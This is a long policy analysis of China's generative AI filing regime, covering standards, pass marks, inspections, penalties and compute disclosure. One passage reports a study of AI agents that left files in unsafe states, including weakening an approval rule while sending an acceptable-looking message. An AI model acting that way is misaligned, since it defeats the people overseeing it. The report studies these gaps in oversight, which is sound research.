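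The seven services cover much of the Chinese phone market. 新浪网's *上线在即？Apple智能完成生成式人工智能服务备案* (2026) lists them as Apple Intelligence, Samsung's Galaxy AI, and services for phones from Huawei, Xiaomi, Oppo, Vivo and Nubia. 第一财经's *网信中国：3款提供手机端侧生成式人工智能服务已备案* (2026) reported that the CAC announced three more in September, including YOYO Claw.

The notices give no reason for the separate class. One plausible reason is that a company can put a filter between a user and a model on its own servers, but has less control over a model on millions of phones, especially when they are offline. Computing power is unlikely to be the reason, since a model that fits on a phone is far smaller than the models a treaty on powerful AI would cover.

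The second class is human-like interactive services, of which the CAC has reported one filing so far. The CAC's December 2025 draft of the separate rules for these services covered those that imitate a person's character, way of thinking and manner of speaking and that engage with users emotionally, such as companion chatbots. Under the draft, a provider would have to remind people to take a break after two hours of continuous use. It would also need a security assessment once it had a million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. The final rules may differ in detail, but the draft shows that the CAC is willing to write numerical thresholds into its rules, although the thresholds for a security assessment are based on the number of users rather than on properties of the model.

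China almost certainly has more than one companion app. Those that completed filing before companion apps had their own class are presumably listed as ordinary generative AI services.

### Apple Intelligence

Apple announced Apple Intelligence, its set of AI features for phones, tablets and computers, in June 2024. The Chinese filing came two years later and is an example of how a foreign company gets through the review.

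The company on the filing is Apple Technology Development (Shanghai), according to 凤凰网's *Apple智能新增平板和笔记本场景备案，国行覆盖范围扩大* (2026). Apple set it up in January 2025 with US$35 million in capital. Business records cited in MacDailyNews' *Apple forms Shanghai data-processing venture* (2025) show that another Apple company, Apple South Asia, owns all of it, so full foreign ownership doesn't rule out a filing.

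Apple needed, or at least chose to have, a Chinese partner for the technology, and it picked the e-commerce and cloud company Alibaba. A senior CAC official had told the Financial Times that foreign companies faced a "difficult and long process" unless they worked with local firms, according to Apple World Today (2025). Alibaba's Qwen model handles requests in China that Apple passes to ChatGPT or Gemini elsewhere, according to 快科技's *国行iPad/Mac能用上AI了！Apple智能备案新增平板、笔记本* (2026).

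The sources disagree about who made the model that runs on the phone itself. Reuters, which 凤凰网 cites, reported in August 2026 that Apple had trained a language model for China with Alibaba's support. Wallstreetcn's *After a Two-Year Wait, Apple AI for China Finally Receives Its "Pass"!* (2026) reports an industry consensus that the core model comes mainly from domestic partners. The type of filing slightly supports Reuters's account. Local registration should have been enough if Apple had only called Alibaba's model, but Apple completed a full filing. However, Nubia's phone service also has a full filing, and it carries the name of Doubao, ByteDance's model, so the CAC may simply want a full review for anything that runs on a phone.

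The Shanghai filing was completed on 8 July 2026. 快科技 gives its number as Shanghai-AppleZhiNeng-202506160057, in which the digits 20250616 look like a date. If the Shanghai office opened the case on that date, 16 June 2025, the review took almost thirteen months. But the digits could mark some other step, and this is only one review.

Apple didn't launch immediately after the number was issued. In July, according to Wallstreetcn, some of its image recognition features for China still relied on a Google search service that doesn't work normally on the mainland. Apple opened a test version to Chinese users on 4 November and planned the public release for December, without the full conversational version of its assistant, Siri.

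The July filing covered only iPhones. On 9 November the Shanghai office announced that Apple had completed the filing for tablets and laptops. Apple therefore had to file again to offer the same service on its other devices.

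## The technical standards and what they test

GB/T 45654-2025, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, sets the pass marks for a company's own tests. It also covers the training data, the people who label it and the running of the service. The State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China issued the standard in April 2025, and the committee TC260 was responsible for the text.

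### TC260 and the drafters

TC260, China's national committee for cybersecurity standards, writes the tests for AI services. Its chairman, Wang Jingtao, is also a deputy director of the CAC, the agency that reviews those services. SESEC (2026), a European project that follows Chinese standard-setting, attended the committee's meetings in spring 2026 and published the agenda. WG9, the working group on AI security, had eleven new texts to discuss, from early proposals to drafts for public comment. Their subjects included AI agents, companion-style services, AI that writes code and the protection of minors.

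Forty-one organisations drafted GB/T 45654-2025. More than half are companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, DeepSeek, MiniMax, the phone maker Oppo and the chip designer Enflame. The list of drafters opens with two state bodies, the China Electronics Standardization Institute and the national computer emergency response centre (CNCERT). It also includes a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security and universities such as Tsinghua, Peking and Fudan.

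Many companies therefore helped write the tests that their own models have to pass. This probably made the tests more practical, and may have made them easier, but outsiders can't tell from the list who argued for what.

### Why a "recommended" standard binds in practice

The letters GB mark a mandatory national standard, and GB/T marks a recommended one. But China Briefing's *China's draft standard on AI application security classification* (2026), an article from a business consultancy, reports that regulators often use recommended standards to judge whether a company complies with binding law. The interim measures of 2023, for example, don't specify how many questions a security assessment must include or how many bad answers are too many. GB/T 45654-2025 supplies those numbers and, according to its introduction, supports filing, registration, testing and evaluation. A company could use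 other tests to try to convince officials, but that would be a considerable risk.

China Briefing reports that intermediaries who help companies meet these requirements quote between 15,000 and 80,000 yuan (about US$2,000 to US$11,000) to handle one generative AI filing.

Officials probably don't enforce every clause equally. CSET's translation editors doubt that the stricter parts are enforceable when Chinese companies compete so fiercely and replace their models so quickly. One of these parts requires a company to have each person's consent, or another legal ground, to use their personal information in training data. No company could ask everyone named in a large collection of web pages. Officials can much more easily enforce the tests of a model's answers, because they can question the model themselves.

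### What changed after TC260-003

The numbers are older than the national standard. Most come from *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (TC260-003), a technical document that TC260 published in February 2024. It required companies filing a service to assess themselves against each provision, attach evidence and submit a report signed by the legal representative and the people responsible for security and legal affairs.

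In May 2024 the two agencies published a draft national standard with the same title, and the final version followed in April 2025. The drafters hardly changed the pass marks but revised a good deal of the rest.

| | TC260-003 (February 2024) | Draft (May 2024) | GB/T 45654-2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction to submit an assessment report when filing | Yes | No | No |
| Assessment of the supply of chips and computing power | Yes | Yes | No |
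| Sentence on self-replication, malware and weapons | Yes | No | No |
| Duty to use only foundation models already on file | Yes | No | No |
| Status of the list of 31 risk types | Normative | For reference | For reference |
| Regular checks of the model for backdoors | No | No | Yes |
| Rules for models that run on users' devices | No | No | Yes |

Of the clauses that were dropped, the supply-chain clause is the most interesting for a treaty. Under TC260-003, a company had to assess the supply-chain security of the chips, software, tools and computing power it used to train and run its model, focusing on whether the supply was continuous and stable. The document also recommended chips with secure boot, which checks software before a machine starts running it.

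The clause was missing from a preliminary draft of October 2023, appeared in February 2024 and remained in the May 2024 draft. The final standard omits it and contains only a rule that companies must separate the systems they use for training from those that serve users. The drafters gave no reason in the text, but one possible reason is that American export controls made it hard for any Chinese developer to show that its supply of advanced chips was stable.

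Even the old clause did not require companies to state how many chips they had or how much computing they had used. But they had to report on each provision, so if they followed the instructions, the CAC should still hold several hundred short assessments of chip supply from 2024 and 2025.

The sentence on severe risks disappeared earlier. In TC260-003, it required providers to be cautious about AI that might deceive humans, copy itself or modify itself, and to focus on the danger that people would use AI to write malware or create biological or chemical weapons. It was in the general provisions, outside the four chapters that companies had to assess item by item, so a company could complete its report without mentioning these risks.

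### The tests and their pass marks

The main tests in GB/T 45654-2025 are as follows:

| What the company checks | Smallest sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Each data source, before and after collection | No fixed number | At most 5% illegal or unhealthy content |
| Training data, by hand | 4,000 items for each type of data | At least 96% acceptable |
| Training data, by machine | 10% of each type of data | At least 98% acceptable |
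| The model's answers, by hand | 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable |
| The model's answers, by machine | 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | At most 5% refused |

Only the 5% limit on data sources and the 90% mark for answers appear in the main text. The other figures are in Appendix B, which gives reference methods for the assessment, so a company can dispute them slightly more easily.

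#### Training data

A "source" can be a website's domain, a commercial supplier or an open-source dataset. A company may not collect data from a source if more than 5% of a sample is illegal or "unhealthy", an official label for undesirable content. If the source passes, the company collects the data, checks it again and discards the source if the data exceeds the same limit.

After that, the company filters everything and does the spot checks. "Types of data" here means text, images, audio and video, so a model that trains on all four needs 16,000 items checked by hand. The machine check covers far more, since a tenth of a modern language model's training text can be hundreds of billions of words. If a company trains on a billion documents and just meets the 98% mark, about 20 million unacceptable documents still remain.

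A separate standard, GB/T 45652-2025, covers data for pre-training, in which a model acquires general knowledge, and for fine-tuning. CSET had found no public copy of the final text by November 2025, but the draft, *Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training and Fine-Tuning Data* (2024), is public. Under the draft, a company attaches a record of the source to every item of data. The record gives the web address for material from the internet, and the dataset name, supplier and contract for material from other organisations. If another AI model generated the item, the company also records the model's version and the date. These records could reveal a fair amount about a training run, but the draft requires the company to keep them, not to send them to the CAC.

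The third standard, GB/T 45674-2025, covers annotation, and its main rules also appear in GB/T 45654-2025. The rules distinguish functional annotation, which teaches a model to do a task, from safety annotation, which makes its answers safer. Annotators must pass an assessment before they start, and nobody may review their own work. For functional annotation, the company checks a sample from each batch and discards the whole batch if it finds illegal content. For safety annotation, a reviewer must approve every item.

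#### Keywords and questions

A company also needs a library of at least 10,000 keywords for filtering data and checking answers, and it must update the library every week. At least 200 keywords must relate to each of the eight political and public-order risks, and at least 100 to each of the nine kinds of discrimination. These minimums total 2,500 keywords, so the company chooses what most of the library covers.

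The main question bank contains at least 2,000 questions, from which the company draws its samples of 1,000. The 90% mark applies to the model's direct output before further processing, which the standard calls "model-generated content". Up to one answer in ten may be unacceptable at this stage because the company still filters answers before they reach users. Testing direct output is consistent with the CAC's demand for a test account without extra moderation.

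Two smaller banks, one of questions the model should refuse and one of questions it should answer, must have at least 500 questions each. Without the second bank, a company could pass by making its model refuse anything remotely political. The questions in that bank have to cover China's political system, beliefs, culture, history and heroic martyrs, among other subjects, so a chatbot that declines to discuss Chinese history at all would fail.

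The company updates all the question banks every month. It writes the questions and sets its own criteria for a bad answer, so a 93% score at one company is hard to compare with a 95% score at another. The standard also suggests that companies use a bank of risky questions to improve the model and then test it again, but it does not require them to keep those questions out of the final test. Officials can correct for this by using their own questions, which is probably one reason they retest the model.

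### The 31 risk types

An acceptable answer contains none of the 31 types of risk in Appendix A of the standard. They fall into five groups:

| Group | Risk types |
|---|---|
| Violations of "socialist core values" (8) | Inciting subversion of state power; endangering national security or the national image; inciting separatism or undermining unity; promoting terrorism or extremism; promoting ethnic hatred; promoting violence or obscenity; spreading false and harmful information; other content that laws and administrative regulations prohibit |
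| Discrimination (9) | By ethnicity; belief; nationality; region; gender; age; occupation; health; other |
| Commercial violations (5) | Infringing intellectual property; breaching business ethics; disclosing trade secrets; monopolistic or unfair competition; other |
| Violations of other people's rights (7) | Endangering physical or mental health; unauthorised use of a likeness; harming reputation; harming honour; infringing privacy; infringing rights over personal information; other |
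| Failures in services with higher safety needs (2) | Grossly inaccurate content; content that is not grossly wrong but too unreliable to help the user |

None of these entries mentions biological, chemical or cyber capability, or loss of human control. An assessor could reasonably count instructions for making nerve gas as a danger to national security or to other people's health, and working malware could fall under content that the law prohibits. But fifty questions about terrorist propaganda are enough for the terrorism entry, and a company can meet the minimum for each type without asking about pathogens, poisons or hacking.

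The tests also measure how a model answers, not what it can do. A model would pass, correctly under this standard, if it knew how to modify a dangerous virus but declined to explain it. Officials would not learn that it had this knowledge, which someone with the weights could perhaps bring out by further training. Loss of control is even harder to detect with such questions, because the worry is mostly about what a system does over many steps when it has tools and some freedom to act.

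### What a pass reveals

The sample of 1,000 questions is large enough to do one job well. Take a model with a true acceptable rate *p*, meaning that it would answer a share *p* of all questions of this kind acceptably. It passes a check if at least 900 of its 1,000 answers are acceptable. If each question is an independent draw, the chance of passing is

P(pass) = Σ C(1000, *k*) *p*^*k* (1 − *p*)^(1000 − *k*), summed from *k* = 900 to *k* = 1000.

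A model that answers acceptably 88% of the time will average 880 acceptable answers out of 1,000, with a standard deviation of about 10. To pass, it needs a result almost two standard deviations above its average.

| True acceptable rate | Chance of passing one check | Chance of passing both checks |
|---|---|---|
| 88% | about 3% | about 0.1% |
| 90% | about 53% | about 28% |
| 92% | about 99% | about 98% |

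The last column assumes that the check by hand and the check by machine are independent and equally accurate. This is not quite true, because the company draws both samples from the same bank, but the pattern is still clear. The test very reliably separates a model at 88% from one at 92%. A model at exactly 90% could pass or fail by chance, so the company would probably train it a little further before filing.

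The same test is almost useless for rare, severe failures. Suppose a model gives workable instructions in one of every 10,000 answers to questions about making a weapon. A sample of 1,000 answers would contain no such instructions about 90% of the time. If one set did turn up, it would count as one of the 100 failures the company is allowed, the same as a rude generalisation about older workers. A service that answered a million of these questions a day would produce about 100 sets of instructions.

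A tester who wanted to be 95% confident that the failure rate was below one in 10,000 would have to ask about 30,000 questions and see no failures. Even then, the test would cover only the kinds of question on the list, while a determined attacker keeps inventing new ones.

A model could also pass while failing every question on one topic. A bank of 2,000 questions needs only 50 about terrorism and extremism. A model that failed all 50 would collect about 25 failures from them in a sample of 1,000, far fewer than the 100 allowed. The refusal test is also unlikely to catch such a model. If 20 of the 500 questions that a model should refuse concern terrorism, and the model answers all 20 and refuses everything else, it still passes about 95% of the time. An assessor would probably notice such a pattern and object, but the pass marks alone would not require it.

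The 90% mark suits a regulator that wants to keep most public answers within bounds and has filters to catch the rest. For dangerous capabilities, a regulator needs a different kind of test, with expert questions on a few subjects and a limit that a single failure can exceed.

### Severe risks in TC260's other work

TC260 does write about severe risks, but in documents that play no visible part in filing. The most important is the *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, released in September 2025. The national emergency response centre led the drafting under the CAC's guidance, according to MLex's *China updates AI safety framework to refine risk controls* (2025). The same three bodies were therefore involved in both the framework and the standard for filings.

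SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* reports that the framework keeps the structure of the 2024 edition but refines the classification of risks and adds principles for grading them. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), the risks covered by the new edition include the misuse of AI for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and effects on the labour market, and the drafters were responding to reasoning models and the spread of open-source models. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) reports that the framework also lists loss of human control as a risk and makes preventing it a governance principle. The grading scheme takes account of where people use a system, at what scale, and how intelligent it is.

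But the framework is not binding, and it contains no pass marks that a company must report when it files. In the same month, TC260 published a guide to emergency response for generative AI, also non-binding, with ten categories of incident and four levels of severity. The guide covers AI-generated cyberattacks and recommends automatic monitoring of a model's inputs and outputs.

The work has since moved closer to something that regulators could apply. In July 2026 TC260 published a draft standard for grading the security of AI applications, which China Briefing describes in some detail. A developer or operator would look at the setting, the task and the system's capability and autonomy, and would then choose one of five levels, from "low" to "extraordinarily major". The strictest applicable level would prevail. China Briefing thinks that the levels could later support heavier filing or licensing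 duties for the riskiest applications. (The article puts the deadline for comments in September 2027, but September 2026 is much likelier, since that would make the consultation exactly 60 days long.)

No public document currently shows that officials test filed models for severe risks. Zhang and colleagues conclude that current Chinese rules mainly address harmful content and security problems. They urge regulators to require evaluations of catastrophic risk, which suggests that the CAC does not already do so.

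Zhang and colleagues also see the numerical thresholds in GB/T 45654-2025 as a sign that regulators are willing to impose standards based on capability. This goes too far, because the thresholds concern whether a model's answers are acceptable. A weaker version of their point is convincing. A capability test would fit into a routine Chinese companies already know, because they build question banks, draw samples and report scores to a regulator.

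China also has people who could design one. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, which helped to draft TC260-003, published a voluntary risk framework with the social enterprise Concordia AI in July 2025. It sets "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" as unacceptable levels of risk for cyber offence, biological threats and loss of control. In a November 2025 report on tests of fifteen Chinese models that write code, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government-affiliated institute, rated two high risk. One concern was how often an untrained person could get a complete attack program from them. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its own models for self-replication and cyber offence, but it hasn't published the results.

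### The planned standard for AI agents

Question banks have a further limit when applied to agents, which use tools and carry out tasks on their own. *Boiling the Frog* (Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models as office assistants in isolated environments. Each scenario began with harmless file edits and later included a risky request. A model failed only if it left a file in a predefined unsafe state, regardless of what it said. The models failed in 44.4% of the scored cases, and in 93.3% of those in the loss-of-control category. ByteDance's Seed 2.0 Lite failed more than 80% of the time overall. The tests in GB/T 45654-2025 would record only an assistant's message, so they would miss a case where it writes an acceptable message while weakening an approval rule in a file.

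China is preparing a mandatory standard for AI agents. The Standardization Administration of China's *国家标准委关于下达《智能体应用安全基本要求》等29项强制性国家标准计划和相关标准外文版计划的通知* (2026) approved the project on 27 June 2026. The CAC, listed under its Party name, is in charge, and TC260 organises the work. China Mobile, the electronics standards institute and the national emergency response centre are drafting the standard and have 18 months, until late December 2027, to finish. SESEC lists a draft with the same English title among WG9's papers from the spring, so some of the work has already been done.

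The standard will be labelled GB rather than GB/T, so companies will have to follow it regardless of how filing officials use it. Its contents are undecided, and the best clue to them is a draft recommended standard that TC260 published in July 2026 on how agents interact with each other and with outside tools. The draft covers identity checks, access control and secure communication, according to MLex's *China seeks views on AI agent interaction security standard* (2026). Rules of this kind limit what an agent can reach, which would reduce the damage if people lost control of it, but they don't test whether the agent would try to get around the limits.

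MLex's *China advances AI-agent governance with draft security guide, mandatory standard* (2026) notes that the agent rules would extend Chinese AI governance beyond content moderation and training data to systems that act autonomously. The rules may also produce another official record. China Policy's *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents* reports that a government policy document mentions a registration platform for agents, but describes it only as under exploration.

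## Inspections, updates and penalties after filing

Once a service has its number, the company must keep the filing up to date. Officials may inspect the service and punish the company for breaches.

### Reporting changes

A company has ten working days to report a change in the information it filed. If it closes the service, it has twenty working days to cancel the filing. These deadlines come from Article 24 of the 2022 recommendation provisions, available in English as DigiChina's *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (2022). Article 17 of the interim measures applies both duties to generative AI.

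Neither text defines "change". The 2022 online form included a version number and launch date, so on a literal reading every new version of a model is a change. A company that updated its model every three weeks would have to report about 17 changes a year.

The CAC's notice of 20 November 2026 records one changed filing in September and October, although 1,112 generative AI services were already on file at the start of September. Many of those services may rarely change, and companies may have reported other changes through the separate algorithm filing, which the notice doesn't cover. Still, Chinese developers released far more than one new model version in those two months, so companies evidently don't report most new versions as changes to their generative AI filings.

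The most likely explanation is that officials attach a filing to a named product rather than to a particular version of its model. DeepSeek's record fits this explanation, since Pi and colleagues found only two DeepSeek entries in the algorithm registry as of November 2025, the first from June 2024, although the company released several new models between those dates. Apple, by contrast, had to complete another filing to extend an existing service from phones to tablets and laptops. Two companies aren't much evidence, but they suggest that a new type of device can matter more to the CAC than a new model. If so, a company could file a modest model and later run a far more capable one under the same filing number.

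The British register is weak in a different way, because its guidance sets no deadline for recording changes and lets departments decide which changes are substantive. The guidance does give examples of changes that a department must record, such as new training datasets or the move from a pilot to full use.

The national standard GB/T 45654-2025 deals with model updates more directly than the filing rules do. One clause requires a company to have a procedure for repeating its safety assessment in-house after "important" updates, but doesn't define "important". Assessors who later visit the company check that a record exists for each such update. The clause doesn't require the company to send the new results to the CAC, so officials may not learn of an update until they inspect.

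For models that run on phones, the company must repeatedly remind users who haven't installed a major update. Several versions of one filed model can therefore be in use at once.

Article 14 of the interim measures also requires a provider that discovers unlawful content to stop generating it, correct the problem by means such as further training, and report to the authorities. A company may therefore have to retrain a model that officials tested before launch, but the article doesn't require a new official test afterwards.

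Cancelled filings are even harder to see than changed ones. The CAC's total for the end of October is exactly the August total plus the new filings, with nothing subtracted for services that closed. The annual figures since the end of 2023 add up the same way. Some services must have closed in three years, so the total, which the notice calls cumulative, almost certainly includes services that are no longer running. The CAC may have a better list internally, since under Article 33 of the 2022 provisions, officials are to cancel a filing themselves if a company closes a service without cancelling it.

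### What inspectors may ask for

Under Article 19 of the interim measures, a provider must cooperate when the authorities inspect its service. On request, it must explain the source, scale and types of its training data, its annotation rules and how its algorithm works. This list ends with the Chinese equivalent of "and so on", so officials can ask about related matters. The provider must also give "necessary" technical, data and other support.

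Under Article 16, the CAC shares this power with the authorities for economic planning, education, science, industry, policing, broadcasting and the press, each within its own field.

Readers of the English translation can easily miss the word that matters most for a treaty, *guimo* (规模), which means scale or size. China Law Translate's version of the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), copied in the AGORA database of AI laws, mistranslates it as "models" (*moxing*, 模型, in Chinese) in the phrase "sources, models, types". Pi (2024) quotes the same words in *Missing Value Chain in Generative AI Governance*. Because the Chinese text says "scale", officials can ask how much data a company trained its model on, a figure that is not among the known fields of the filing form.

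An inspection can go beyond a filing in other respects as well:

| | In a filing | In an inspection under Article 19 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must answer | Providers whose services meet the public-opinion test | Any provider of generative AI services to the mainland public |
| When | At filing, and when the filed information changes | When officials inspect |
| Training data | Names and sources of datasets, perhaps optional in the 2022 form; further information in the generative AI review | Source, scale and types |
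| Annotation rules | A document, in the generative AI review only | An explanation on request |
| Algorithm | A written description of architecture and logic | An explanation of the mechanism, with technical support if necessary |

The first row follows from the wording of the measures. Article 17 requires only services that meet the public-opinion test to file, but Article 19, which covers inspections, has no such limit. A provider that never had to file could still have to answer an inspector's questions.

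Pi traces the inspection power to the rules on recommendation algorithms and deep synthesis. Article 28 of the 2022 recommendation provisions required companies to keep network records and give inspectors technical and data support, but it didn't mention training data. The interim measures added training data after ChatGPT had made large training datasets a public issue.

Like the rest of the measures, this power covers only services offered to the mainland public. Officials can ask a company with a public chatbot about the model behind it, but they would have a weaker case for asking about a larger, unreleased model that the company was still training.

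Article 19 also requires a company only to "explain" its data and algorithm, and doesn't mention handing over the dataset, the source code or the model's weights. An official could argue that such access is "necessary" support, and few Chinese companies would want to challenge that in court, but the text doesn't settle the question.

Pi also raises the problem that the measures use "provider" both for companies that train a model and for those that only build an app on one. The app companies have no access to the training data or to the developer's design choices. This problem has grown since Pi wrote, because 955 registered applications now run on filed models. An inspector who asked the company behind one of these applications about the size of the training data would probably have to ask the model's developer as well.

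### The officials' duty of confidentiality

The second paragraph of Article 19 requires bodies and staff who take part in security assessments or inspections to keep confidential any state secrets, commercial secrets, private matters and personal information they learn in the course of their duties. They may not leak this information or unlawfully provide it to others.

The duty covers "relevant bodies" as well as people, so an outside organisation that tests models for the CAC would have to observe it too. The duty also applies to the assessment before launch.

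Article 29 of the 2022 provisions contains a similar duty but doesn't mention state secrets. The drafters may have added state secrets later because generative AI providers could serve government customers or train on sensitive data, though they gave no reason in the text.

### Penalties on paper

The two sets of rules give officials these powers:

| Breach | Legal basis | What officials can do |
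|---|---|---|
| Failing to file, to report a change or to display the number | 2022 provisions, Article 31 | Warn or publicly criticise the company and order it to correct the breach; if it refuses or the case is grave, suspend its information updates and fine it 10,000 to 100,000 yuan |
| Getting a filing by concealing facts or giving false materials | 2022 provisions, Article 33 | Cancel the filing and warn or publicly criticise the company; in grave cases, impose the same suspension and fine |
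| Breaching the interim measures | Interim measures, Article 21 | Apply the penalties in national laws; if those laws have none, warn or criticise the company and order a correction, then suspend the service if it refuses or the case is serious |
| Offering a non-compliant service from outside the mainland | Interim measures, Article 20 | Have the relevant bodies take technical or other measures against it |

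The maximum fine, about US$14,000, is tiny for a large technology company. It is only slightly more than the 80,000 yuan that some intermediaries charge to handle one generative AI filing, and a tenth of the largest subsidy that Shenzhen offers for a successful algorithm filing.

Losing access to customers is a much stronger threat. Officials can block a launch or force a takedown, and Pi and colleagues add that the people responsible may face criminal liability in extreme cases. App stores increasingly help keep unfiled services off the market. Huawei's store has added a special check for generative AI filings and labels, according to the CAC's statement of 6 July 2026. Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026) reported that by September the stores run by Huawei, Xiaomi, Oppo and Vivo had adopted stricter vetting standards, which included rechecking apps they already listed. A company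 with no filing number may therefore lose its store listing without a formal order from the CAC.

This works well against a company that never filed, but much less well against one whose filing is out of date. A store can easily check whether an app has a number, but it can't tell from the number whether the company has replaced the model.

### The Cybersecurity Law since January 2026

Article 21 of the interim measures refers first to national laws, including the Cybersecurity Law, so amending that law can change the penalties for AI companies even if the measures stay the same. The legislature amended the law in October 2025. According to Zhang and colleagues, the new text covers the monitoring and assessment of AI risks and security oversight of AI, and encourages the use of AI in cybersecurity. In its January 2026 digest, the law firm Merits & Tree reported that the amended law had taken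 effect and described it as a foundation for AI governance.

The amendments give the CAC's work on AI a stronger legal basis, because the CAC's own rules rank below national laws. They also raised the law's maximum fine to 10 million yuan for the most serious cases, but that fine is for breaches of duties in the law itself, such as protecting networks and stopping prohibited content. A company that forgot to report a new model version would be far more likely to face the small fines in the filing rules.

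### Enforcement in 2025 and 2026

The CAC enforces its AI rules mostly through campaigns lasting several months, in which local offices look for particular kinds of violation. These campaigns have targeted missing filings in each of the past two years.

From late April 2025, Shanghai's CAC office targeted six types of violation, including unregistered AI services, apps that digitally undress people and unauthorised copies of faces and voices. By June, about 2,700 non-compliant AI agents had been removed, according to TechNode's *Shanghai cracks down on illegal AI content on major platforms* (2025). The article doesn't break this figure down, so the agents may have been removed for missing paperwork, harmful content or both.

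The 2026 campaign gave filings more prominence. The CAC launched it at the end of April with plans to check large models' registration, their safety review mechanisms and the security of their training datasets, according to Xinhua's *China launches campaign to rectify improper AI content production* (2026). The July statement lists failure to file or register large models first among the campaign's targets. In the first phase, local offices dealt with more than 14,000 websites, apps, agents and other AI products. They also had nine open-source datasets taken offline, so the campaign covered training data as well as finished services.

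The first phase of the 2025 campaign had covered only about 3,500 AI products, according to MLex's *Chinese Internet regulator cracks down on AI-technology misuse in new initiative*. The fourfold increase suggests a much larger effort, though there were also far more AI products to find in 2026. MLex's *China removes 14,000 illegal AI products in nationwide cleanup* (2026) uses the word "removed" for the later figure, but the Chinese verb, *chuzhi* (处置), means "deal with" and can include milder measures than a takedown.

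The best-documented penalty against a well-known company was for labelling violations rather than filing violations. In April 2026 the CAC found that three ByteDance products, the video editor Jianying, the app Cat Box and the image generator Jimeng, had not properly labelled AI-generated content. It directed the local office to summon the operators, order corrections and issue warnings, according to GMT8 Press' *The Cyberspace Administration has lawfully dealt with websites and platforms* (2026). Xinhua's *Chinese internet platforms punished for AI-generated content labeling violations* (2026) reported that the people responsible were also penalised. The CAC cited the Cybersecurity Law, the interim measures and the labelling rules in the case.

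In September the agency published another batch of cases. *Key Takeaways from the CAC's Latest Enforcement Cases* (HexCode, 2026) highlights one about intermediary services for large-model APIs, roughly firms that pass customers' requests on to other companies' models. These firms matter for the filing system because they could give the public access to models that nobody has filed in China.

The rest of the year's enforcement mostly concerned labelling. The CAC had already concluded several investigations into unlabelled content in February, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration published batch of typical cases regarding investigations into online platforms* (2026). China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) attributes the year's tougher enforcement mainly to the labelling requirements and new rules for particular sectors.

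None of these accounts describes a company punished for a false or outdated filing, or an inspection in which officials asked for the size of a training dataset. Either may have happened without publicity. But regulators publicise cases partly to warn other companies, and so far they have warned them about failing to file or to label. Companies have had little reason to fear that anyone will check an earlier filing against their current model.

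### Whether the CAC can check what it receives

Sheehan and Du took the ByteDance employees' use of metaphors as a sign that the CAC might lack the expertise to understand the filings. In 2026, Pi and colleagues still had doubts about whether the CAC could check them.

The ByteDance meeting is weak evidence about the agency today. It took place before the state had reviewed any chatbots, and even competent engineers use metaphors with people outside their field. The CAC's reported use of outside testers may mean that it lacks staff, but many regulators hire laboratories, and GB/T 45654-2025 is explicitly meant as a reference for third-party evaluation institutions as well as officials.

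Capacity has probably grown since then. Companies completed almost four times as many filings and local registrations in September and October 2026 as in January and February, when Digital Policy Alert recorded 94. The backlog that lawyers described in 2024 has therefore probably eased, though faster processing could also mean lighter checks.

The July statement gives some idea of what local offices now do. Beijing combines companies' own checks with regular patrols, technical screening and follow-up of tips. Guangdong uses technical patrols, manual review and on-site supervision, and summons companies that break the rules. Zhejiang has looked at how well models moderate content, whether their training text is safe and whether anyone has poisoned it (planted data to distort a model's behaviour). It has also had companies run frequent regression tests, which check that an update hasn't brought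 back old faults. The CAC is describing its own work, so it probably flatters the offices, but the Zhejiang measures in particular require staff or contractors who understand how models fail.

The standard also makes inspections easier for non-specialists, because its reference methods specify which documents to request and how many to sample. To check data sources, for example, an assessor samples at least 10% of the company's records and verifies the share of illegal or unhealthy content in each.

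A check of this kind catches widespread carelessness much better than deliberate concealment. Suppose a company has 200 source records, two of them false, and the assessor draws the minimum of 20. The chance of drawing at least one false record is

1 − (180/200) × (179/199) ≈ 19%.

The assessor would then have to notice that the record was false. If the company left a source out of its records, no sample of those records could include it.

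Officials would also struggle to check the figures they can request under Article 19. If a company reported that it had trained a model on five trillion words when it had used fifteen trillion, officials couldn't find the error by questioning the chatbot. They would need storage records, training logs or staff willing to talk, and someone able to interpret the evidence. The published accounts of the CAC's inspections don't describe such work.

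In 2022 Sheehan and Du compared the algorithm registry with China's early attempts to control the internet. Those attempts looked clumsy, and many observers called them futile, but officials tightened control once they understood the industry well enough. The comparison has held up well for models' public outputs, because officials can test the models themselves and users can report bad answers. It gives less reason to expect effective oversight of training, because nearly all the evidence is inside the company.

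## What the filings show and leave out about compute and training

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations, called floating-point operations (FLOP), that a developer uses to train a model. Lawmakers in Europe and California use it as a rough first sign of how powerful a model may be. The CAC doesn't publish this figure for any model, and no public document shows that companies have to report it when they file.

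### What the CAC learns about a model

The table below covers eleven facts that a foreign government would probably want to know about a powerful model. "Unknown" marks facts that the CAC may already collect. Outsiders can't tell, because companies get the generative AI filing form from their provincial office, and neither the form nor any completed report is public. "Arguable" marks facts that Article 19 of the interim measures doesn't name but that an inspector could try to get under its looser wording.

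| Fact | Published by the CAC | Given to the CAC in a filing | Obtainable on inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's identity | Yes, for the company that files | Yes | Yes |
| Model name | Yes, usually without a version | Yes, with a version number in the 2022 algorithm form | Yes |
| Parameter count | No | Unknown; companies describe the architecture | Probably, as part of explaining the algorithm |
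| Training data sources | No | Yes, in uncertain detail | Yes |
| Data volume | No | Unknown | Yes |
| Training compute | No | Unknown | Arguable |
| Chips used | No | Unknown | Arguable |
| Data centre location | No | Unknown | Arguable |
| Training dates | No | Unknown; the 2022 algorithm form has only a launch date | Arguable |
| Dangerous-capability results | No | Not asked for in the known tests | Arguable |
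| Internal use | No | Not asked for | Probably not, if the model has no public service |

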